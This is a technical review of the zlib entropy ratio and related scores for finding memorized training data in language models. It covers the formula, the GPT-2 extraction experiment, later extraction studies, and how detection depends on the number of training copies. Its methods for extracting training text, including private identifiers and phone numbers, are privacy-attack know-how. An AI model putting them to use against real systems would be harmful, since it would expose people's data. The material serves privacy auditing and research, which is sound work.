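# The zlib entropy ratio as a test for memorized training data

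## How the ratio is calculated and why it might reveal memorization

The zlib entropy ratio is a score that helps judge whether a language model has memorized a text. It divides the model's loss on the text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, by the text's size after compression with zlib, a general-purpose compression library. A low value means that the model predicts the text far better than a simple compressor can, and one possible reason is that the text was in the model's training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) introduced the score to pick out memorized passages from text generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The score has since become a standard baseline for methods that try to tell training texts from other texts.

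### Loss, perplexity and the two tasks

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the tokens that came before. The loss on a text of n tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually occur:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

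With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Because the exponential is an increasing function, ranking texts by loss or by perplexity gives the same order.

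Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss is some evidence that a text was among them. This is the oldest idea behind membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Texts that were in it are called members, and all others are non-members. Extraction is the separate task of getting the model to output training text verbatim. Membership inference needs a candidate text, which extraction can produce without establishing whether it comes from the training data. Carlini and colleagues combined the two by sampling a large number of texts from GPT-2 and ranking them by membership scores, hoping that copied passages would rank highest.

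### Why low perplexity is not enough

Carlini and colleagues first ranked the samples by perplexity alone. This found memorized text, such as the entire MIT software licence, but only text that had probably occurred many times in the training data. It also turned up many samples that GPT-2 had not memorized. Most of these false positives repeated a single phrase, such as "I love you. I love you". After a few repetitions, the next token is nearly certain from the context, so the model can predict it without having memorized any training document. Other samples were text so common as to be uninteresting, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which they call trivial memorization.

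A low loss has at least two possible causes. The text may be easy for any competent predictor, or this particular model may have learned it. To tell these apart, we need a second measure of how easy the text is, from a source that has not memorized it. One option is a reference model, a second language model whose loss shows how predictable the text is in general. But good reference models are hard to find. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several and found that most performed poorly. A good one should have training data of the same kind as the target model's but largely disjoint from it, and developers who all collect text from the web end up with overlapping data. A compressor predicts text much more crudely, but it has no training data, so it cannot have memorized the text.

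### How zlib measures a text

zlib compresses text with DEFLATE, which Deutsch (1996) described in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* as a combination of two older techniques. The compressor first looks for strings of three or more bytes that already occurred in the previous 32 kilobytes. It can replace a repeated string with a pointer that gives its length (at most 258 bytes) and the distance back to the earlier copy. Bytes without a match stay as they are. Huffman coding then assigns short bit patterns to common bytes and pointers, and longer patterns to rare ones.

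A pointer can copy more bytes than the distance it reaches back, because it can reuse bytes it has just added. In Deutsch's example, the last two bytes are X and Y, and a pointer with length 5 and distance 2 adds X, Y, X, Y, X. A phrase repeated to fill a page therefore takes up only the space of its first occurrence plus a few pointers. Deutsch estimates that ordinary English usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

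The length of the output is the compressed size, which Carlini and colleagues call the zlib entropy of the text. The ratio is then

zlib ratio = loss ÷ compressed size

and low values suggest memorization.

To illustrate the intended effect, suppose a model generates three 256-token samples: a repeated phrase, a list of headlines it memorized in training, and a passage of new prose.

| Sample | Loss | Perplexity | Compressed size | Zlib ratio |
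|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 0.1 | 1.11 | 40 bytes | 0.0025 |
| Memorized headline list | 0.6 | 1.82 | 600 bytes | 0.001 |
| New prose | 3.0 | 20.1 | 600 bytes | 0.005 |

The repeated phrase ranks first by perplexity, but the headline list ranks first by the ratio. This is because zlib compresses the phrase into a fifteenth of the space, which raises its score fifteenfold relative to the other two samples.

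A factor of fifteen may not be enough. If the model's loss on the phrase is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the phrase scores 0.00025 and returns to the top of the list. In this example, the filter fails when the loss on the phrase is below 0.04. The method doesn't rule this out, because the loss on a repetitive text can get very close to zero, while the compressed text must still contain the first occurrence and the pointers.

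### Versions of the formula

Carlini and colleagues describe the numerator as GPT-2's perplexity when they introduce the method, but as the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the loss, when they list the scores for their evaluation. They count the compressed size in bits. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) also uses bits, with perplexity in the numerator, and the survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) uses bits with loss in the numerator. In *Win-k*, Arkhmammadova et al. (2025) divide the loss by the compressed size in bytes.

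Such a difference matters mainly if it changes the order of the texts, because membership scores are judged almost entirely by that order. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stricter measure is the true positive rate at 1% false positives, the share of members caught when the threshold wrongly flags one non-member in a hundred. *RECALL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures because wrongly declaring a text to be a member can do far more harm than missing one.

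Switching from bytes to bits divides every score by eight but doesn't change either measure. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect them either. Inverting the fraction reverses the order, so that high values suggest membership, but it loses no information as long as the reader knows which direction indicates membership.

Using raw perplexity in the numerator, instead of its logarithm, changes the ranking. The repeated phrase, with a loss of 0.01, scores 1.01 ÷ 40, or about 0.025, and the headline list scores 1.82 ÷ 600, or about 0.003. The headline list's lower score keeps it ahead of the phrase, whereas the version with the logarithm had moved the phrase back to first place. Perplexity never falls below 1, so reducing an already very low loss barely changes the score. Among texts with a loss near zero, the score therefore depends almost entirely on compressed size.

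Most later work uses the loss. Duan and colleagues divide loss by compressed size, and they built their *MIMIR* benchmark and software around this score and four others. Perplexity is still used as the numerator in some work. Takahashi and Ishihara (2026), who present a current software library in *Fast-MIA*, call the method "PPL/zlib" and define it as the ratio of perplexity to compressed size. They also remark that for language models the loss corresponds to perplexity. The two do rank texts identically on their own, but they can rank them differently once each is divided by the text's compressed size. Anyone comparing published results for "zlib" should therefore check which numerator was used.

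### A misreading of the rationale

A text's zlib-compressed size doesn't depend on the model, so it is the same whether the model trained on the text a hundred times or never. Several published explanations of the ratio get this wrong. Xie and colleagues, for example, give the standard formula but justify it by saying that members have lower entropy and so compress to a smaller size than non-members. If members did compress better, that would hurt the method, because a smaller divisor raises the ratio and makes a member look less memorized.

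*AttenMIA* (2026) makes a different mistake, describing the method as compressing the sequence of token losses, when the compressor works on the text itself. Takahashi and Ishihara observe that highly redundant training samples tend to have both low perplexity and small compressed sizes. They may well be right, but the ratio struggles on such samples because the two effects cancel. *Bag of Tricks* had a similar idea and tried multiplying perplexity by compressed size, on the grounds that both tend to fall when the model is confident. Both can fall on repetitive text, but compressed size does not depend on the model's confidence. Neither the product nor the ratio gave more than a marginal improvement in that paper.

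According to the *MIMIR* documentation, a sample's compressed size approximates its local difficulty. All the evidence of memorization is in the numerator, while the denominator, the compressed size, discounts texts that would have been easy to predict anyway.

### The ratio as a comparison of two code lengths

Loss and compressed size can both be read as the length of a file. A model's negative log-likelihood equals the minimum number of bits needed to represent the data with that model. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* recounts how John X. Morris and colleagues built a measure of memorization on this principle. Multiplying the loss by the number of tokens and converting to base 2 therefore gives the size to which the model could compress the text.

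In the invented example, the model would encode the headline list in about 28 bytes, which is 5% of the 600 bytes zlib uses. The new prose would take 139 bytes, compared with 600 for zlib (23%), and the repeated phrase, at a loss of 0.1, would take 5 bytes, compared with 40 (12%). The order is the same as before because all three samples have 256 tokens. A low ratio means that the model encodes a text in far fewer bytes than a compressor with no training.

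Comparing the two has some theoretical support. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) prove that under idealized conditions the best possible membership score is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability under the true distribution of human writing. The proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. If a text makes up k of the N training examples, such a model gives it probability k/N. If the text's natural frequency is q, its expected number of occurrences is Nq, so the optimal score, k/(Nq), is the ratio of actual to expected occurrences. Real models are far from this ideal, partly because they usually train on their data only once. In practice, q is also unknown.

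Koike and colleagues class the zlib ratio among the methods that replace the unknown distribution with a substitute. They describe that substitute as a table of byte frequencies from Huffman coding. This description omits zlib's pointers to earlier strings, which account for most of its compression of repeated phrases. Even with the pointers, the substitute is a very rough model of human writing.

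The zlib ratio also departs from the theorem by dividing one code length by the other, whereas the logarithm of a quotient of probabilities is a difference between code lengths. Subtraction would give the headline list a score of 572 bytes saved and the repeated phrase about 35, and the phrase could never score as high as the list, however low its loss. But subtraction would put the new prose, with 461 bytes saved, far above the phrase and not far below the memorized list. It also favors long texts, which have more bytes to save.

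### What length does to the score

The standard formula also has a problem with length. It tends to give longer texts lower scores, because compressed size grows with the text and loss, which is averaged over tokens, does not. Suppose a model has the same loss, 2.0, on two invented documents. One compresses to 250 bytes and scores 0.008, and the other compresses to 2,000 bytes and scores 0.001. The difference comes entirely from compressed size, not from the model's training. The second document also gets the same score as the memorized headline list, even though its loss is more than three times as high.

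This was not a problem in the original experiment, because every GPT-2 sample had 256 tokens. Later benchmarks limit the problem by restricting text length. Duan and colleagues took texts from documents of more than 100 words and cut them off at 200 words, so the lengths differ by at most a factor of about two. WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, sorts them into groups of length 32, 64 and 128. Lengths can vary much more in a mixed collection of emails, articles and books, and neither Duan and colleagues' formula nor the definition in *Fast-MIA* corrects for this.

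One remedy is to use the total loss instead of the average, so that the numerator and denominator both grow with the text. Koike and colleagues write the score this way in their overview of methods. If the two documents above have 100 and 800 tokens, their total losses are 200 and 1,600, and both score 0.8. The correction is unlikely to be perfect, since zlib has more earlier strings to refer back to as a text gets longer, but it removes most of the effect of length. The two versions rank samples identically when the samples all have the same number of tokens.

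Most published studies of length examine whether membership inference works better on longer texts. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks* concludes that it does, probably because a longer text contains more that a model could have memorized. For the zlib ratio, *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) reports rank correlations between text length and AUC of 0 to 0.39 across ten test splits of legal opinions, web pages and code, so the benefit is modest and uneven. Because these figures describe how well the score separates members from non-members at a given length, they don't show how often a long non-member would outrank a short member in a mixed collection, which is the problem to expect from the arithmetic above.

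### Short texts, other languages and common knowledge

Zlib can do little to compress very short texts. It shortens text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and a single sentence seldom contains strings long enough for this to save space. The format defined in *ZLIB Compressed Data Format Specification version 3.3* (Deutsch and Gailly, 1996) also adds a two-byte header and a four-byte checksum to every output. A sentence's compressed size is therefore roughly its length plus a constant, so the ratio's denominator hardly distinguishes an easy sentence from a hard one. Deutsch and Gailly recommend giving the compressor a preset dictionary of likely strings for short inputs, but the usual formula for the ratio doesn't include one.

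Compression can still help on fairly short passages. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) combines zlib with a different membership score that compares a text with the model's own sampled outputs and needs no token probabilities. The combination beat that score alone at every length from 32 to 256. The paper gives the usual explanation that compression reduces the influence of repeated substrings.

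The compressed size depends partly on the script, because UTF-8, the most common text encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and usually three for a Japanese or Chinese character. This may matter little within a single language, but a ranking that mixes languages compares numbers on different scales. *Fast-MIA* has a setting for languages written without spaces, but adjusting for word boundaries does not by itself put the byte counts on a common scale. Takahashi and Ishihara also cite research in which membership inference behaves differently outside English.

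The most serious weakness is that zlib uses only the text it is compressing, so the survey's description, that it "compresses and filters out common text sequences", is true only of sequences that recur within that text. The numbers from 1 to 100 are the standard example of trivial memorization. The string ", 4" recurs throughout the forties, so zlib can point back to it, but it still has to encode a pointer and a digit for each new number. A language model that has learned to count needs almost no bits to encode the same sequence. Carlini and colleagues expected compressors to catch many trivial cases. They were right about repeated patterns, but a counting sequence can easily have a low ratio and escape the filter.

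Famous quotations are even more likely to score low. zlib compresses a well-known line from *Hamlet* no better than a new sentence of similar length and spelling, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of documents that contain the line. The low ratio correctly indicates that the model has memorized the line, but it is misleading evidence about a particular document, because an essay written after training ended can score low just by containing the same quotation. A good reference model would also predict the line easily, which would cancel the effect. zlib can't do this because it has no knowledge of the world.

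## What the ratio found in text generated by models

Carlini and colleagues tested the ratio on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI never released this dataset, so the researchers could not tune their methods on it, but they could search the public web for copied passages and ask OpenAI to check them afterwards.

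### The GPT-2 experiment

The researchers generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with each of three methods. The first, top-n sampling, started from an empty text and drew each token from the 40 most likely ones. The second used a high sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes its output more varied. The temperature started at 10 and fell to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so the samples could open in unusual ways and then follow a memorized passage. The third method began each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from a separate scrape of the web.

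They then ranked each set of samples by six scores. Two were perplexity alone and the zlib ratio. Two more divided GPT-2's loss by the loss of a smaller reference model, either GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Medium, which had the same training data but less capacity to memorize it. The lowercase score compared a sample's perplexity before and after converting it to lowercase, which should make a memorized passage much harder to predict. The window score took the lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens, to catch a memorized passage surrounded by new text.

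This produced 18 ranked lists. The researchers chose 100 of the top 1,000 samples in each list, skipping near-duplicates and favoring the highest ranks, so about half came from the top 250. One of four authors searched the web for each chosen sample and marked it as memorized if a non-trivial part of it exactly matched text on a web page. The creators of GPT-2 then compared all 1,800 samples with the training data.

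The result was 604 unique memorized examples. The table gives the number confirmed in each list of 100.

| Score | Top-n | Temperature | Web prefix | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 | 172 |
| Reference model: Small | 41 | 42 | 58 | 141 |
| Lowercase | 53 | 22 | 60 | 135 |
| Window | 33 | 28 | 58 | 119 |
| Reference model: Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 | 116 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 | 51 |

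The totals add up to more than 604 because some examples appear in several lists.

The zlib ratio found the most memorized examples with all three sampling methods. Its lead over perplexity is far too large to be chance. Its lead over the runner-up is only four to seven examples per method, which could be chance for any one method but is less likely to be chance across all three. The gain over perplexity was smallest for samples with a web prefix. Perhaps these contained less of the repetitive text that has low perplexity without being memorized.

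These success rates are more impressive because copied text is rare. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) later found that 0.135% of the tokens GPT-2 generated belonged to copied strings of at least 50 tokens. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred 256-token samples would contain such a string. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the 2021 study also accepted shorter matches, but it suggests that ranking by the ratio made copied text many times more common among the candidates.

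### Common text and rare secrets

Of the 172 examples in the zlib lists, 40 were news, 31 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, and 14 were forum or wiki entries. Across the whole experiment, many of the news examples were lists of headlines from one website, The Hill, all in the same template. The ratio works well on such lists because the headlines share little wording that zlib could compress.

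Most of the text the ratio found occurs often in the training data. Carlini and colleagues cared more about text from only a few documents, since leaking it is more likely to violate someone's privacy. Their 604 examples included 35 with high-entropy content, such as random identifiers. One was an 87-character string that appeared ten times, all in one training document. The zlib lists contained one high-entropy example, compared with 13 for the Small reference model, 10 for Medium and 8 for the window score.

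This is surprising because random characters are the hardest text for zlib to compress, so a memorized identifier should have a very low ratio. The likely explanation is that zlib doesn't compress ordinary English much better. At Deutsch's compression rates, English takes about 3 bits per character, while a random hexadecimal digit takes at least 4, so an identifier in the middle of a sample hardly changes the sample's compressed size. A small language model needs only about 1 bit per character for English but about 4 for an identifier it has not memorized, so the identifier stands out much more.

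The ratio was the most precise of the six scores but a poor tool for finding rare secrets. Someone auditing a model for leaked personal data would have done better with a reference model, despite its lower overall success rate.

### What the design cannot show

The experiment measured precision among highly ranked candidates, not recall, which is the share of all memorized text that a score recovers. The researchers inspected 1,800 of 600,000 samples and did not check how much memorized text lay further down the lists. They call their total "an extremely loose lower bound" on what the samples contained.

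A ranking also can't recover text that the model never generated, and what GPT-2 generates depends heavily on the prompt. It correctly produced 25 digits of π from "3.14159" when it always chose the most likely token, and 799 from "pi is 3.14159". GPT-2 couldn't reliably reproduce any of the 273 examples from web prefixes when given the same prefix, but it could reproduce nearly all of them when given everything that came before the memorized passage.

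### Ranking continuations of a known passage

Later work often starts from a passage whose opening is already known. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* used GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model, and 1,000 test passages that each occurred once in the model's training data. The model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and generated several candidates for the next 50. The candidate with the best ranking score counted as correct only if every token matched.

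Ranking by perplexity picked the correct continuation for 37.0% of the passages, and dividing perplexity by compressed size raised this to 37.1%. The ratio did slightly worse on other measures. The average number of wrong tokens per continuation rose from 19.6 to 20.2, and with the answers sorted by score, the ratio gave about 317 correct ones before the hundredth error, compared with about 326 for perplexity. These figures come from a single trial, so zlib probably made no difference. Better ways of generating the candidates raised precision to about 49%.

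The contrast with GPT-2 probably comes from differences in the candidates. In the 2021 experiment, they included repeated phrases, licences and new prose, whose compressed sizes differ greatly. Here all the candidates continue the same passage and have the same number of tokens, so their compressed sizes are likely to be similar and dividing by them changes little. Also, no score can pick out the correct continuation when it is not among the candidates.

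Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, repeated this test with 11 ranking scores, including the zlib ratio with loss in the numerator. With their best generation method and 20 candidates per passage, ranking by the zlib ratio selected the correct candidate for 50.1% of passages, compared with 50.8% for plain likelihood. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 48.7% and 49.0%. The ratio did not beat likelihood with any of the six generation methods they tried.

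They also tested whether the scores could tell correct top-ranked continuations from incorrect ones. This is closer to the original use of the ratio, because it compares texts from different passages. Both scores were useful, but compression added almost nothing to likelihood. On the larger set, the ratio had an AUC of 0.829 and likelihood 0.833, compared with 0.642 for a classifier that used only the words of the texts. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of the incorrect continuations, the ratio identified 40.4% of the correct ones and likelihood 39.4%.

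The ratio performed about as well as likelihood when Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails containing phone numbers and tried to tell correctly recovered numbers from wrong ones. The ratio's AUC was 0.905 on one model and 0.912 on the other, compared with 0.906 and 0.913 for likelihood. Phone numbers all compress to about the same size, so dividing by that size barely changed how they ranked.

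### Does compressibility predict memorization?

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, tested whether compressibility alone predicts how closely a model reproduces its training data. They gave models 100 tokens of a training text and compared the next 50 tokens of output with the real continuation. They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Their measure of compressibility was the continuation's zlib-compressed length divided by its original length. It does not include the model's loss, so their results bear only on the denominator of the zlib ratio.

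For OLMo-1B, the correlation between compressed length and edit distance was about 0.6 across 240,000 individual texts. The model tended to reproduce compressible texts more closely, but with many exceptions. Huang and colleagues attribute this noise to the shortness of the texts, since 50 tokens can cover only about 0.1% of the model's vocabulary. So they pooled all continuations with the same edit distance and measured each pool as a whole.

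Pooling made the zlib results worse. The correlation with edit distance was −0.264 for OLMo-2 7B and −0.692 for OpenLlama-7B, so the pools that the models reproduced less closely were, if anything, slightly more compressible. The entropy of the token frequencies in each pool, a simpler measure that ignores token order, did much better, with correlations of 0.945 and 0.814 on the same two models. This relationship between entropy and edit distance is called Entropy–Memorization Linearity.

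There are two reasons to doubt that it mainly reflects memorization. First, models reproduce few texts exactly or almost exactly, so the pools at short distances are small and contain few distinct tokens, which by itself tends to lower the entropy estimate. When Huang and colleagues divided the entropy by the maximum possible for that number of distinct tokens, the trend reversed, with a correlation of −0.906 on OLMo-2 7B.

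Entropy and edit distance are also correlated in text the model never trained on. The correlation was 0.965 for about 3,000 samples from LiveBench, a benchmark with questions newer than OLMo-2's training data. OLMo-2 cannot have memorized these questions, so much of the relationship probably reflects how predictable the text is. The fitted lines for trained and untrained text do differ, and the paper uses the difference to judge whether a whole dataset was in the training data. According to the paper, this method cannot predict memorization for a single text, which is what the zlib ratio is meant to do.

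### Matching output against known text

Much of the extraction research since 2023 has needed a ranking score less, because researchers can now check a model's output directly. The 2021 study needed one because four people checked samples by searching the web by hand. This was slow, so it mattered a great deal which 1,800 samples they checked.

Nasr and colleagues removed this bottleneck by checking every output with a computer. They prompted models with short strings of web text, much as in 2021. For models with public training data, they built a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the dataset that makes any string quick to find. An output counted as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. To choose this length, they compared news articles written after the datasets were collected, found no shared strings longer than 25 tokens apart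 from direct quotations, and doubled that number.

GPT-2's training data was not available, so Nasr and colleagues searched for matches in 9 terabytes of public web text instead. In a billion generated tokens, they found 165,628 unique memorized strings of 50 tokens. The 2021 total of about 600 is not directly comparable, since one long copied passage can contain many such strings and they generated over six times as much text. But they conclude that the earlier attacks had mostly been working and that researchers had lacked the means to verify it. Their method still required a match to have high entropy, which excluded trivial text such as repeated whitespace and lists of numbers.

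Researchers who already have the training text can skip the search. They usually test for discoverable extraction, giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether its most likely next tokens, chosen one at a time, match the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test misses passages a user could obtain by asking repeatedly. In one example, the test missed a passage because the correct token was the model's second choice at a single position. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation.

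They therefore calculate the probability of success over many attempts. If q is the chance of producing the exact continuation once, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a probability q = 0.162 of generating the known text in one attempt, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of generating it at least once. q is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the known tokens under the chosen sampling method, so it can be calculated without repeated sampling. With ordinary sampling, q equals e raised to the power of minus the total loss. It therefore uses the same information as the numerator of the zlib ratio, but gives the chance of a leak without comparing the loss with anything else. A high q does not prove memorization, because a model can also continue a counting sequence it has never seen.

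Several studies from 2026 take this approach. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that Llama 2 70B reproduced 7.24% of the tested sequences from *The Great Gatsby* under the older test, while 20.91% were extractable under the probabilistic measure. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* adapts the measure to models that don't have to generate text from left to right. *Extracting books from production language models* compares the output of commercial models with the books themselves. Its longest near-verbatim match with the first *Harry Potter* novel, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words, which is long enough to recognize as copying without a subtle score.

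Extraction research still uses the zlib ratio, but in the 2025 comparison by Al Sahili and colleagues it is one baseline among many. It may still be useful when researchers have no copy of the text to match against, for example when a model may have trained on private messages. However, rare secrets matter most in those cases, and the ratio was weak at finding them in the GPT-2 experiment.

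## How detection depends on the number of training copies

Most of the text that the zlib ratio found in GPT-2's output was text that websites repeat, such as licences and templated headlines. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied how much the method depends on that repetition. People who build web datasets usually remove duplicate pages, but the same quotation, notice or advertisement can still appear on many different pages. The public web datasets OpenWebText and C4 both contain millions of 400-character passages that occur ten or more times.

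The number of training copies first affects detection when the model generates text. A passage that occurs ten times in the training data appears in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurs once, so passages with a single copy seldom reach the ranking stage.

### Repeat counts in generated text

To test the ranking stage, Kandpal and colleagues generated text with a 345-million-parameter model trained on OpenWebText and searched the training data for it. They grouped the copied passages by how many times each occurs in the training data, from 1 to 800. As non-members, they used 25,000 generated passages that do not appear in the training data. They tested three of the 2021 scores: zlib, lowercase, and a reference model (GPT-2 Small). Their zlib score inverts the ratio, dividing compressed size by perplexity.

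For passages with one copy in the training data, all three scores had an AUC close to 0.5. The AUCs rose with the number of copies, and the best for highly repeated passages was 0.90. The reference model score had the highest AUC at nearly every repeat count, above the zlib score.

A test with an AUC near 0.5 can still detect a few easy cases. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, the reference model identified 10% of single-copy passages, a hundred times the rate of guessing, and up to 60% of highly repeated passages. If it had ranked the other 90% of single-copy passages at random, its AUC for single-copy passages would have been only 0.55.

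### Why rare copying calls for a strict threshold

Kandpal and colleagues used such a low false positive rate because only about 1 in 1,000 of the generated 100-character spans was copied. A million spans would include about 1,000 copied ones and 999,000 others. The table shows how many of each a score would flag under different assumptions.

| Copied spans identified | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
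|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |

At a 1% false positive rate, ten out of every eleven flags would be wrong even if the score found every copied span. The other two rows use the reference model's results for highly repeated and single-copy passages. In practice the copied spans would include both kinds, and most of the correct flags would be on repeated text.

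### Removing duplicates from the training data

If repetition drives these results, removing it should weaken the attack. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one trained on C4 and one on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. They generated a million samples with each model, then tested the scores on 25,000 copied and 25,000 new sequences from each.

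| | Original C4 | Deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique copied 400-character sequences | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC, zlib | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUC, lowercase | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| AUC, reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplicating the training data reduced the amount of text the model copied from it by a factor of about 21. It also lowered the AUC of the zlib and lowercase tests, but barely changed the AUC of the reference model test.

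The AUC figures are harder to interpret than the counts, because the two models memorized different passages. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages a deduplicated model still reproduces may be unusual in some way that makes them easy to detect. We therefore can't infer from the comparison how a passage's score would change if its extra copies were removed.

The zlib score of 0.67 on deduplicated data is also oddly high, given that zlib was near chance on single-copy passages in the earlier test. The second test used a larger model and longer passages, either of which could have raised the score. Near-duplicates may also have remained, since the procedure removed only exact repeats.

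Comparing passages by repeat count has a similar weakness, because the groups differ in more than their number of copies. A passage that occurs 800 times on the web is probably boilerplate, while one that occurs once probably isn't.

### Hubble: assigning the number of copies at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing the repeat counts themselves. They collected book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Before inserting the texts, they removed 7,540 training documents that matched any of them, so that the counts would be accurate. They also trained matching "standard" models on the same web data without the insertions.

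The texts with zero copies serve as non-members. Because the inserted texts were chosen at random, members and non-members don't differ systematically in style, date or difficulty. The table gives AUC values for passages from little-read Project Gutenberg books, with models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column shows a control, a standard model that never trained on any of the passages.

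| Copies | zlib, 1B model | Loss, 1B model | zlib, 8B model | zlib, 8B control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.551 | 0.480 |
| 16 | 0.533 | 0.552 | 0.722 | 0.474 |
| 64 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.535 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.544 |
| All inserted passages | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.622 | 0.497 |

The control AUC varies around 0.5 by chance, depending on which passages fall into each group. For these books, it ranges from 0.474 to 0.544. The 1B model's results for 1, 4 and 16 copies all lie within that range, so the dip at four copies could be due to chance. For this model, the zlib ratio first clearly distinguishes the two groups at 64 copies and separates them perfectly at 256.

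Detection requires fewer copies with the 8B model. At 16 copies, the ratio's AUC is 0.722, compared with 0.474 for the control on the same passages. There is slight evidence of detection at four copies (0.551 against 0.480) and almost none at one.

Pooling all the inserted passages gives an AUC of 0.543 for the 1B model, which describes none of the groups well. It averages results that range from chance to perfect detection, and Wei and colleagues assigned fewer passages to the higher repeat counts. If more of the test set's members had been repeated many times, the same score would have had a much higher AUC on the same model. This is a reason to distrust any single AUC from a benchmark whose repeat counts are unknown.

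### Comparison with other scores

The ratio did no better on benchmark questions. For questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its AUC on the 1B model was 0.502 with one copy, 0.556 with 16 and 0.670 with 64. Plain loss reached 0.748 with 64 copies. The biographies were somewhat easier to detect, perhaps because they all follow the same template and so differ less in difficulty. With 64 copies, the ratio reached 0.899 on them and loss reached 0.928.

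The zlib ratio did better than loss in two of 30 comparisons, by at most 0.003, tied in five and did worse in 23. The comparisons covered both models, all three kinds of text and all five repeat counts. Random assignment probably explains the result, because it makes members and non-members equally compressible on average. Dividing by compressed size therefore has no imbalance between the groups to correct, but it can still add noise when the texts vary in length.

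Min-K%++ was usually the strongest of the four scores that Wei and colleagues tested. It refines Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k per cent of a text's tokens. Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's log-probability for the value expected at that position, so that positions where the next token is hard to predict lower the text's score less. On MMLU questions with 16 copies, its AUC was 0.681 on the 1B model and 0.943 on the 8B model, compared with 0.556 and 0.775 for zlib.

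Min-K%++ had a smaller advantage with one copy, where it would have been most useful. It scored between 0.509 and 0.522 on the 1B model and between 0.545 and 0.580 on the 8B model. With 256 copies, it did slightly worse than the simpler scores on the 8B model, falling to 0.949 on the books, where loss and zlib both reached 1.0. Wei and colleagues found this surprising and don't explain it.

### The count is not the whole story

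Detection depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the training data, so the ratio does not start to work at a fixed number of copies. Wei and colleagues trained 8B models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same insertions, and the model with the larger corpus memorized less at almost every repeat count. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run, so 64 copies might produce a weaker signal there. But the largest commercial models also have far more parameters, which increases memorization.

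In fine-tuning, by contrast, the dataset is small, so each copy makes up more of it. Al Sahili and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Qwen model could complete over 94% of the phone numbers that had appeared five times in its fine-tuning data, and that even one appearance carried a significant risk. But one pass is not always enough. *JUMP* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.506 for zlib after one epoch of fine-tuning a diffusion language model, and every other method tested was also close to chance.

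Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them evenly. They measured this with likelihoods and question-answering tests, not with the zlib ratio, but a text whose likelihood has returned to normal can't have an unusually low ratio either.

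### What one exposure leaves behind

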